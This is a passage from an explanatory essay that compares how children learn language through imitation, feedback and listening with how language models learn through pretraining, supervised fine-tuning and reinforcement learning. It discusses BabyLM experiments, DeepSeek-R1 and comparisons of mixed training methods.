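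Even if parents react differently to mistakes, the difference may be too small to learn from. Suppose a mother rephrases 20% of her daughter's ungrammatical sentences and 12% of her grammatical ones. If the girl thinks a sentence is equally likely to be right or wrong, hearing it rephrased raises the probability of a mistake to 20/(20 + 12), or about 63%. If her mother doesn't rephrase it, the probability falls to 48%. The girl would have to say the same wrong sentence more than 100 times, on average, to be 95% sure it was wrong. Gary Marcus made a similar calculation in 1993 and got a figure of more than 85.

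This calculation treats a recast only as a hint that something was wrong. But "You went to the park?" also contains the correct verb, so the boy could learn it by imitation without tracking how often his father rephrases things.

### Trials and demonstrations

Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, tried to give a language model both parts of a recast, the judgement and the example. They first trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, on ordinary text prediction and saved more than 100 copies during training. Each copy then continued 25,000 sentence openings. They used these continuations to train another model to estimate, from a piece of text, how much training the model that produced it had received.

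The fully trained GPT-2 became the teacher, and an untrained one became the student. In three steps out of every four, the student just learned to predict text. In the fourth, it received the first five tokens of a sentence and wrote the rest, and the teacher wrote its own continuation of the same opening. Both continuations earned a reward:

$$r = \log\frac{\hat{n}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training steps the student has completed, and $\hat{n}$ is the number after which an ordinary model would typically write similar text. With base-10 logarithms, text typical of step 5,000 gets a reward of 1 if the student is only at step 500, and −1 if it is already at step 50,000. Similarly, parents are delighted by a one-year-old's first words but would worry if a six-year-old could say no more than that. An RL algorithm then adjusted the student using both continuations and their rewards.

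To separate the effects of trials and demonstrations, Ma and colleagues left each of them out in turn. They measured how many steps the student needed to get halfway from its worst predictions of a word to its best. These are the results for words on a standard checklist of young children's vocabulary, converted from logarithms:

| What the student learned from | Steps, with speech and simple text | Steps, with books |
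|---|---|---|
| Text only | 850 | 1,000 |
| Text and its own trials | 720 | 1,120 |
| Text and demonstrations | 300 | 460 |
| Text, trials and demonstrations | 130 | 290 |

Trials without demonstrations made little difference, perhaps because nearly everything a beginner writes is bad, so rewards differ little between attempts. Demonstrations helped by themselves, and adding trials usually helped further. The exception was books, where demonstrations alone did better on these words than demonstrations with trials when Ma and colleagues averaged over stricter definitions of learning.

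When Ma and colleagues had the student predict the trial and demonstration sentences without using the rewards, it learned at almost the same rate as with text only, so the extra text alone doesn't explain why it learned faster with rewards. They also found that the student learned verbs and function words, such as "the", better when it had used them more in its trials, and they suggest that practice helped. But a model also uses a word more once it has learned it, so this is weaker evidence than the comparisons in the table.

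Having a teacher mostly helped students learn faster. By the end of training, students with and without a teacher had learned a similar number of words, and after further training on a set of language tasks they scored 67.5 and 67.2, respectively. The method doesn't obviously use less computation either, since the teacher had already trained for 100,000 steps and the student for only 10,000.

The teacher never sees what the student wrote, though Ma and colleagues call this corrective feedback. A father who hears "I goed to the park" keeps his son's meaning and changes the verb, while this teacher writes an unrelated sentence that begins the same way. The teacher also does this in every trial, and Ma and colleagues warn against applying their result to children, who get demonstrations much less often. The experiment shows that judgements and examples can work well together, which is a reason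 to take recasts seriously. We can't learn from it whether parents provide enough of them.

### Talking with an artificial parent

The parents in Brown and Hanlon's transcripts cared about meaning, and being understood could also be a useful reward. Xu, Ralston and colleagues tested this in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) with a GPT-2 model of only 2.9 million parameters. They first trained it to predict about 725,000 words that parents had said to babies up to a year old. The model then held 25-turn conversations with Google's Gemini, which played a parent in everyday scenes such as exploring a box of textured objects. Gemini also rated how easy each of the child model's utterances was to understand, on a scale from 0 to 100, and an RL algorithm used these ratings as rewards.

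The ratings rose by roughly 12 points over 4,000 rounds of training. The child model's utterances also became slightly but steadily more like those of real 20-month-olds. Xu and colleagues think that a learner with little grammar makes itself understood by speaking simply, so pressure to be understood may push it towards toddler-like speech.

The model's grammar and grasp of word meaning didn't consistently improve. One test used made-up words, as in "This is a wug. Now there are two…", and the model chose the correct form for 5 of 11 words before the conversations and 4 afterwards. In another test, it had to pick the odd one out of three words, such as "banana" from "mommy", "banana" and "baby". Its score rose from 51% to 52%, a gain of one correct answer. The model's internal grouping of nouns, verbs and other types of word stayed the same.

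This isn't very surprising, because Gemini's instructions allowed an utterance to count as understandable without being well formed, so the model could earn rewards without improving its grammar. The result fits the idea that parents who respond to meaning teach children to communicate, and that grammar comes mostly from listening. However, the improvement in being understood was measured by Gemini's ratings, which the model had also trained on, and a second language model's ratings agreed with Gemini's only moderately ($r = 0.57$).

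In *Learning to Speak Like a Child*, Levandovsky, Manaseryan and Kennington (2025) trained models on transcripts of children, then used RL to make them coherent and toddler-like for uses such as robots and virtual characters. People who talked with two robots helped evaluate the results, and models with under a billion parameters worked well enough. The goal was to make models sound like two-year-olds, which is different from making them learn as two-year-olds do.

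*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports attempts to teach language with rewards inspired by child development. The best of these models chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and a standard comparison model scored 72%. Much of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the starting model had learned only from dialogue. However, the models became better than the comparison model at tracking objects as they moved between boxes, with a top score of 36% against 28%.

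Most of these experiments rely on a single language model to simulate a good parent. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) instead trains four reward models, one for each kind of feedback, on records of what children said and how their caregivers replied. This seems a more realistic way to study the question Brown and Hanlon raised, since the rewards reflect the inconsistency of real parents.

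### How much language a child hears

Large language models train on around ten trillion words. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023 according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), asks researchers to train the best model they can on far fewer. Its main track allows 100 million words of text, and a smaller track allows 10 million. Since 2025, models have been allowed to go through their text about ten times.

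These limits are supposed to resemble what a child hears, but estimates of that vary. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) reports that they assume a child hears 2–7 million words a year. At that rate, hearing 10 million words would take between one and a half and five years, and 100 million at least 14. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child hears between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Over 13 years, the highest rate in the first estimate gives only about the lowest total in the second, although both estimates rest on the same 2017 study.

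For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded eight American children at home for up to 990 days and obtained 6 to 27 million words for each child. The highest total works out to at least 10 million words a year, excluding anything said outside the home. So 100 million words may be about right for a ten-year-old in a talkative family, but it is high for a three-year-old, who can already say a lot.

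Raviv and colleagues also trained a program on each child's recordings, day by day in the original order. It learned to predict the next fragment of speech from what came before, without any text or reward, and picked up thousands of words at roughly the same pace as the child. It needed to replay some speech from earlier days at the end of each day. The match with individual children is less impressive because three of the program's settings varied from child to child. The program also heard a clean synthetic voice reading the transcripts, not the noisy original recordings. Still, it seems that a learner can pick up many words just by listening.

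The text in the challenge is also unlike a child's experience. Less than a third of the standard 100 million words comes from speech to children, and the rest includes film subtitles, children's books and a simplified encyclopedia. Adding more child-directed speech may not help, since Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, note that some of it makes models do worse on standard tests. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children get more out of additional speech as they go along, while GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of child-language transcripts do not, even when the number of words is matched.

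### The interaction track

In 2025, the challenge added a track in which a student model could learn from a larger teacher model. The organisers' example was closer to a recast than Ma's method was. The student was given half a passage to continue, and the teacher rewrote the continuation to improve its grammar, coherence and relevance. The student was then trained to predict the corrected text and to prefer it to its original continuation.

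Mayer Martins and colleagues won the track with a GPT-2 student that told stories. It always started from the same fairy-tale opening, and the teacher gave each story between 0 and 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{1.4}\left[\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{9} + 0.4\,\frac{L}{100}\right] + r_{\text{KL}}$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the teacher's scores, $L$ is the length of the story in tokens, up to 100, and $r_{\text{KL}}$ is a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. Ignoring the penalty, a perfect story of full length earns 1, but full-length nonsense still earns 0.29.

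The researchers started RL after different amounts of text prediction. A student model trained on only 20 million words learned to write longer stories that still scored almost nothing, apparently because the reward included a bonus for length. Students trained on 90 or 200 million words improved most. After RL, the 90-million-word student outscored one trained on 500 million words without RL. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that a million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of text prediction.

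That comparison makes interaction look more effective than it is. The million words don't include the stories the student wrote itself, which could have come to as many as 33 million tokens. The student was also trained with the same opening and scores that the researchers used to judge it, while the 500-million-word student had no training for this test. The evidence that a student needs to read first is more convincing, and it agrees with Ma's finding that a beginner learns very little from its own attempts.

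On the challenge's broader tests, interaction made only a small difference. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these scores, where "human-likeness" covers things like whether a model finds the same words difficult as human readers do:

| Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
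| GPT-2, corrected by a teacher | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, rated on its stories | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, text only | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as training on text. GPT-BERT had the best average, but it has a different design and also learns to fill in missing words, so we can learn little about feedback from its lead. Among the GPT-2 models, those with a teacher did slightly better overall, gaining on human-likeness but losing about a point on language tasks. With only one model of each kind, these differences could be due to chance.

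How the teacher helps the student may also matter. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) trained small models to give relevant replies in conversation. Training the student to prefer the teacher's replies and stay close to them helped more than fixed examples from a teacher, which helped only a little.

The organisers dropped the interaction track for 2026 because it had attracted too few entries and none had beaten the models in the main track (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Teachers are still allowed in the main tracks, where they can give up to 100 million rewards. Edman and Fraser's entry led a new multilingual track when they submitted it. They used a larger model to summarise and translate the training text rather than to give feedback.

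Many entrants to the challenge also try curriculum learning, usually by training on easier text first. But *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, reports a significant improvement from curriculum learning in only one case. Changes to the model's design, its training objective and the preparation of its text helped more consistently. Results from the 2025 round were similar.

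### Learning stages in GPT-2

Children learn some kinds of sentence before others, and language models may do the same even when nobody arranges their training data in a teaching order. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles, each from a different random start. Every 100 training steps, they gave each model 96 tests, most of which checked whether it assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. They compared results on three of these tests with the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost 6 years. The children tended to use simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", and then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw".

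In 46 of the 48 models, the three matching skills appeared in the same order as in the children. Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in $10^{35}$, but their calculation treats the models as independent. The models all learned from the same text and generally picked up skills in similar orders, so the 46 matches may be closer to one independent result than to 46. Three skills can come in six orders, so a single shared order would have a one-in-six chance of matching the children's.

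The match is also weaker for the third stage. In "The dog that the boys chase barks", "barks" has to agree with "dog", although "boys" is nearer. The models did no better than chance on relative clauses like this one, where the two nouns differ in number. They passed the test overall because they did well when both nouns were singular or both plural, and agreeing with the wrong noun still gave the right verb. A much larger GPT-2, trained on over 200 times as much text, got more than 75% of the difficult sentences right. The smaller models therefore seem to have learned a shortcut by the time they reached the "stage" at which children start to use relative clauses.

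The order in which the models learn skills also depends on how learning is measured. For the comparison with children, Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model scored above 55% on it. When they instead measured how long the models took to reach 90% of their final score on each skill, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills learned and one complicated type of question was among the first. They suspect that the second measure is unreliable for skills the models never learned well.

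All these models learned from a single signal, the next token. Like the robot that followed sideways looks first, they show that stages can appear without a change of signal. The models learned skills in parallel but at different speeds, and within the first 300 steps their scores were already improving on 95% of the tests they eventually passed. Someone who checked only whether each skill had passed a threshold would have seen the skills arrive one by one. The children were tested in a similar way, since each provided one sample of speech and a skill counted as learned if it appeared there. A two-year-old who never uses relative clauses may already be learning about them.

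Evanson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models learned simple sentences early because they are simpler or because they are more common. Researchers could find out by training new models on text with as many relative clauses as simple sentences. The same experiment would be impractical with children, because no parent could talk that way for long.

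## Large language models: imitation, reward and attempts to merge them

The BabyLM challenge limited models to roughly as much language as a child hears. Large language models have no such limit, and their usual training order of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then RL resembles the staged account.

### The sequence since InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made this order standard. It started from GPT-3, a pretrained model that could continue almost any text but often failed to do what a user asked. People hired by OpenAI wrote good answers to sample requests, and the engineers fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. Then people ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the engineers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a score, $r$, chosen to fit

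$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and about 88% of the time if it scores two points more. Finally, an RL algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Because the model was getting worse at other tasks, OpenAI also mixed some ordinary text prediction into this last step, so even the original sequence partly combined imitation with reward.

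Engineers have since added rewards that need no human judgement. A program can check whether the final number in a maths answer is right, or whether code passes its tests. A language model can also judge which of two answers is better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness that learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model had judged each pair four times, with the answers in shuffled order in case it favoured whichever came first.

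### Whether pretraining is imitation

Pretraining is imitation in the narrow sense that it minimises the behavioural cloning loss, with the writers of the text as demonstrators. It uses far more language than any child hears. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A child who heard 10 million words a year would need about a million years to hear that much.

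Children's imitation also differs from a language model's in ways besides the amount of text. A girl who copies her father tying his shoelaces has to work out how to make the same movements with her own hands, which is the correspondence problem. She has chosen to watch him rather than her little brother, and she wants to go outside. A language model has no body, so it never faces the correspondence problem. It doesn't choose whom to copy, and the loss treats a physics textbook and an angry comment alike unless engineers filter the text. The copying doesn't serve any goal the model already had. Text also tends to leave out how the writer reached a conclusion. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that solutions written by people often omit the reflection and checking that went into them.

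Dupoux and colleagues class text prediction as learning from observation, along with the way babies pick up the speech sounds of their native language. This seems a better comparison than imitation, because a model that learns to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" has picked up a fact as much as an action. On this view, language models begin roughly as babies do, by absorbing patterns in language. The closest thing to a child's imitation comes later, when the model is fine-tuned on examples of how an assistant should answer. But babies also learn by trial and error from their first days, while a language model normally doesn't act until it has finished training on text prediction.

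### Why reward usually comes last

DeepSeek's RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. Attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $G$ is the number of attempts and std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

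Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed. How often the model learns something therefore depends heavily on how good it already is:

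| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 30% | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| 99% | 0% | 92% | 8% |

If fine-tuning on examples raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, the same amount of RL produces about twelve times as many useful comparisons. This is the same problem as the lock with four buttons. Making more attempts instead would take a lot of compute, since a model with a 1% success rate needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding once. The table overstates the difficulty a little because some problems are easier than others. A model that averages 1% may solve a few of them often and can start learning from those.

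Examples also help because a program can reward an answer only if it can find one in the model's output. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) applied RL to one of Meta's Llama models without SFT first. Every run failed because the model rambled and the checker had nothing to score. *ACLArena* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that learn to search for information. Without SFT, RL made them produce fewer valid actions and more answers that hit the length limit. When SFT came first, most of the improvement in ability came from RL.

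RL doesn't always contribute more, though. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), all three models tested learned to use chemistry software better from examples alone than from reward alone, with pass rates 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points higher. An example shows the model every step, while RL gives it one number for a whole attempt. The reward also scored only the model's use of the software, not its final answer, so RL couldn't teach it how to report a result.

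### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without first being fine-tuned on worked examples. It trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 16 attempts at each problem. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for marking its reasoning and answer separately. Over 10,400 training steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to go back and check its own work.

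R1-Zero's starting score helps explain why this worked. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in about 7% of groups, far below the 92% in the table.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a small set of examples with readable, conversational reasoning, then applied RL. It used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned again on these and on general material such as writing. In the last stage, another round of RL, the rewards came from both checkable answers and the reward models for helpfulness and safety.

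Accounts differ on the size of the starter set. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions "thousands" of examples, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the number above 100,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of the examples were R1-Zero's solutions, which people had filtered and corrected. So R1 was partly imitating a model that had learned by trial and error.

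DeepSeek published scores for each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | ArenaHard (quality of general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after starter examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After first RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Compared with R1-Zero, the model with starter examples was 25 points better at following instructions and 19 points worse at maths. The examples improved how the model presented its answers but not how well it reasoned, and it needed RL to recover most of the lost maths points. The final R1 beats R1-Zero by less than one problem on AIME, a 30-problem competition. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, it still scored lower, with 78.8 against R1-Zero's 88.1.

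These results fit DeepSeek's suspicion that human examples would limit what a model could discover, but they don't isolate the effect of those examples. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, and found that this made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

Both models started from a pretrained model that had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights. R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning on example answers, but it still relied on the imitation learning done in pretraining, which was far larger.

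### Memorising and generalising

A model may learn different things from SFT and RL even when both produce similar scores on familiar problems. Chu and colleagues tested this by changing the rules after training. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model followed directions through a city, using "north" and "east" in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

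Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, which had a success rate of 11.5% with the new card rule. More SFT reduced this to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. In the city, the share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with SFT and rose to 91.8% with RL. Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

The gain from RL in the card game was small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. RL improved performance under the new rule by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. RL also couldn't restore the performance of a model that had already had too much SFT.

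Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler reason for the collapse. After reproducing it in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they told the Sokoban model to answer with numbers but scored its answers as though the old words, such as "up", were still correct. It did about as well as it had in training. The model could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction, which had never changed during training. Like the cloned driver that brakes when the dashboard light comes on, it could match its training examples without using the right cue.

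When Lin and colleagues varied the words during training, the model trained with SFT could handle new ones. For harder puzzles it also needed examples with worked reasoning, and with both changes it matched or beat RL. But the worked examples came from a model that had learned the tasks through RL, so the result shows that one model can learn from another's trial and error, not that trial and error is unnecessary.

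Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They noticed that RL usually trains on eight attempts at each maths problem, while SFT trains on a single solution. When they used eight solutions per problem for SFT, it did about as well as RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, even though 98,000 of the roughly 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of the solutions from an RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one, did better than RL.

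Surprisingly, wrong answers helped, probably because many of them contain correct steps. Larger sets also included more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and Hou and colleagues think these are what carry over to other subjects. So the SFT loss doesn't prevent a model from generalising. The examples it trains on matter more, and the best ones so far have come largely from RL.

### What a model forgets

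Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with RL and dozens with SFT on mathematics, science questions, use of software tools, and a robot task. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of old skills. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial losses in old skills.

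A toy task illustrates their explanation. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must classify it as even or odd by naming any even or any odd digit. Suppose the digit is a 4 and the network already tends to answer "4". RL rewards that answer, so the network barely has to change. An SFT label might be "8", which is also correct but forces the network to change a lot for no benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended closely on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in language models.

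A little algebra shows why SFT can move a model so far. For a demonstrated answer $y^*$ to a question $x$, the SFT update is equal to an RL update with an unusual reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The fraction is the reward, which is zero for every answer except the demonstrated one and grows as that answer becomes less likely. A demonstrated answer earns 2 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 1,000 if the probability is 0.001. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest towards the demonstrated answers it was least likely to give. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also treats SFT as a special case of RL, and suggests that techniques for one may work for the other.

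If forgetting depends on this distance, well-chosen examples should solve the problem. In the toy task, when Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a practical version for language models. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused forgetting if they were all generated before training, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. RL's advantage seems to come from learning on-policy, and using reward is only one way to do that.

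### New abilities or better odds

RL might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only make it more reliable on those it could solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only the first.

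*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern across several families of models. RL improved the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original model could solve problems that the trained one could not. The paper concludes that the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the originals. Other researchers call this effect sharpening.

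There have been several replies. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL project, in which a model trained with much longer RL solved some problems that the original model had failed despite many attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which a model that had the separate skills for a task, but had never seen them combined, learned through RL to combine them in ways that also worked on new problems.

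*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that SFT may cause the sharpening. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy with RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL. On school maths problems, RL after SFT improved first-attempt accuracy but slightly reduced pass@32, while RL without SFT improved both. They think a model already trained on solutions explores less during RL.

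This is good evidence that the result depends on what came before RL, but 32 attempts aren't many. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 32 attempts about 72% of the time, so a better pass@32 could still come from making the original model's rare solutions more common. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a new ability. If RL turns an answer that appeared once in a million attempts into a reliable one, a user has gained an ability, even if we say the model already had it.

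The results of RL depend heavily on pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows this with chess. The researchers pretrained models of many sizes on human games, fine-tuned them on artificial examples of reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They could predict a model's performance after a given amount of RL from how well it had predicted human moves.

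### Ways to merge the signals

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the usual argument against separate stages, which is that SFT alone can push a model too far in one direction before RL can correct it. The simplest alternative is a weighted sum of the two losses, as in *AMFT*. SRFT sets the weight according to how uncertain the model is. HPT, the method in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, switches between the two signals. It trains the model on the example if every attempt at a problem fails, and on the model's own attempts otherwise. This gives a weak model something to learn from in the 92% of groups that would otherwise teach it nothing. ReLIFT similarly collects problems that are hard for the model, then pauses RL to fine-tune on a batch of their solutions.

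LUFFY puts the expert's solution into the group. If a model fails seven times and the eighth solution comes from an expert, the expert's gets an advantage of 2.6 and the failures get −0.4, so there is always something to learn. The difficulty is that the expert may write things the model would hardly ever write. In this kind of RL, the push on a token is roughly proportional to the probability $\pi$ that the model gives it, so a surprising step with a probability of 0.01 would get about a ninetieth of the push on an obvious one with a probability of 0.9. LUFFY replaces $\pi$ with

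$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two tokens get almost equal pushes, and the model can learn the step it would have missed. A related method, Prefix-RFT, gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it finish.

On-policy distillation reverses LUFFY's arrangement. The learner writes the answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, judges every token of it. The learner tries to minimise

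$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything the learner has written before it. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the sum. This is DAgger's idea applied to text, since the advice concerns situations the learner has got itself into. It also avoids the weakness of a single score per attempt, because the learner finds out where it went wrong. But it needs a better model to learn from, and it gives the learner no direct reason to become better than its teacher.

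Other researchers have moved RL into pretraining. Bansal and colleagues describe methods in which the model writes reasoning before it predicts the next token or sentence, and is rewarded if the reasoning helps it match the real text. Any document can supply the answers, so nobody has to write problems. This would give a language model something like a child's trial and error throughout training, though it can only guess what comes next.

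Bansal and colleagues kept ordinary pretraining and tested how early RL could start. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's score on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all eight attempts in a group about 85% of the time, so a low success rate evidently slows RL but does not prevent it. However, some of these early runs never began to improve, and RL was less effective on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining helped RL more than quadrupling the model's size.

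### Sequence against mixture

Many papers reported that a merged method beat SFT followed by RL, but *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that several of these comparisons relied on faulty software. To save memory, engineers often split a batch of examples into pieces and add up the adjustments from all of them before changing the model. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used program, discarded every piece except the first. A smaller bug in another program gave too much weight to tokens in short answers. The bugs affected the SFT models used for comparison, but not the merged methods. Fixing both bugs raised the average SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0.

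Limozin and colleagues then compared the methods using the same examples and eight attempts per problem. They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves, once each, and took the other merged methods' scores from the original papers:

| Training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
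| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The plain sequence scored clearly highest on mathematics and came second to SRFT on other subjects. Extra computing doesn't explain this, because a version with a tenth as many RL steps scored 55.6 on mathematics and used about half as much computing as LUFFY.

The gap is largest for Llama, which was pretrained on much less mathematics than Qwen. After SFT, Llama solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of RL. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30%. This is an example of the group-of-eight problem. LUFFY's expert solution gives a weak model something to learn from, but the model evidently learns more slowly from one expert solution among failures than from SFT before RL.

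The result covers only mathematics and two fairly small models. Limozin and colleagues also point out that nobody had tried a merged method on a model that had already had proper SFT, which might work better than either approach. Their comparison is still the most careful available, and it gives reason to distrust earlier claims for merged methods when the experiments used the same software.

Improving supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be more useful than merging it with reinforcement learning (RL). *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a form of SFT that keeps the model's answers varied. This helps the RL stage that follows, because a model learns nothing from attempts that are all identical. In one comparison, this form of SFT raised the score after RL from 53.7% to 58.7%, and the two-stage method also beat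 LUFFY and other merged methods.

Bansal and colleagues mixed the two methods by calculating one update from SFT and one from RL at each step and applying the average. Among methods that used one example per problem, this gave the best pass@32 at every point in pretraining. It also preserved the model's other skills, while methods with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points on general tests. But the mixed model's first attempts were worse than those of models trained with SFT or RL alone. The mixture might therefore suit a mathematician who can check many candidate proofs, but it would not suit someone who wants one reliable answer.

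The choice between imitation and reward is also made less sharp by standard RL for language models, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, much like the penalty that kept AlphaStar close to human play. For R1-Zero, the penalty was very small, and the engineers replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved from its starting point.

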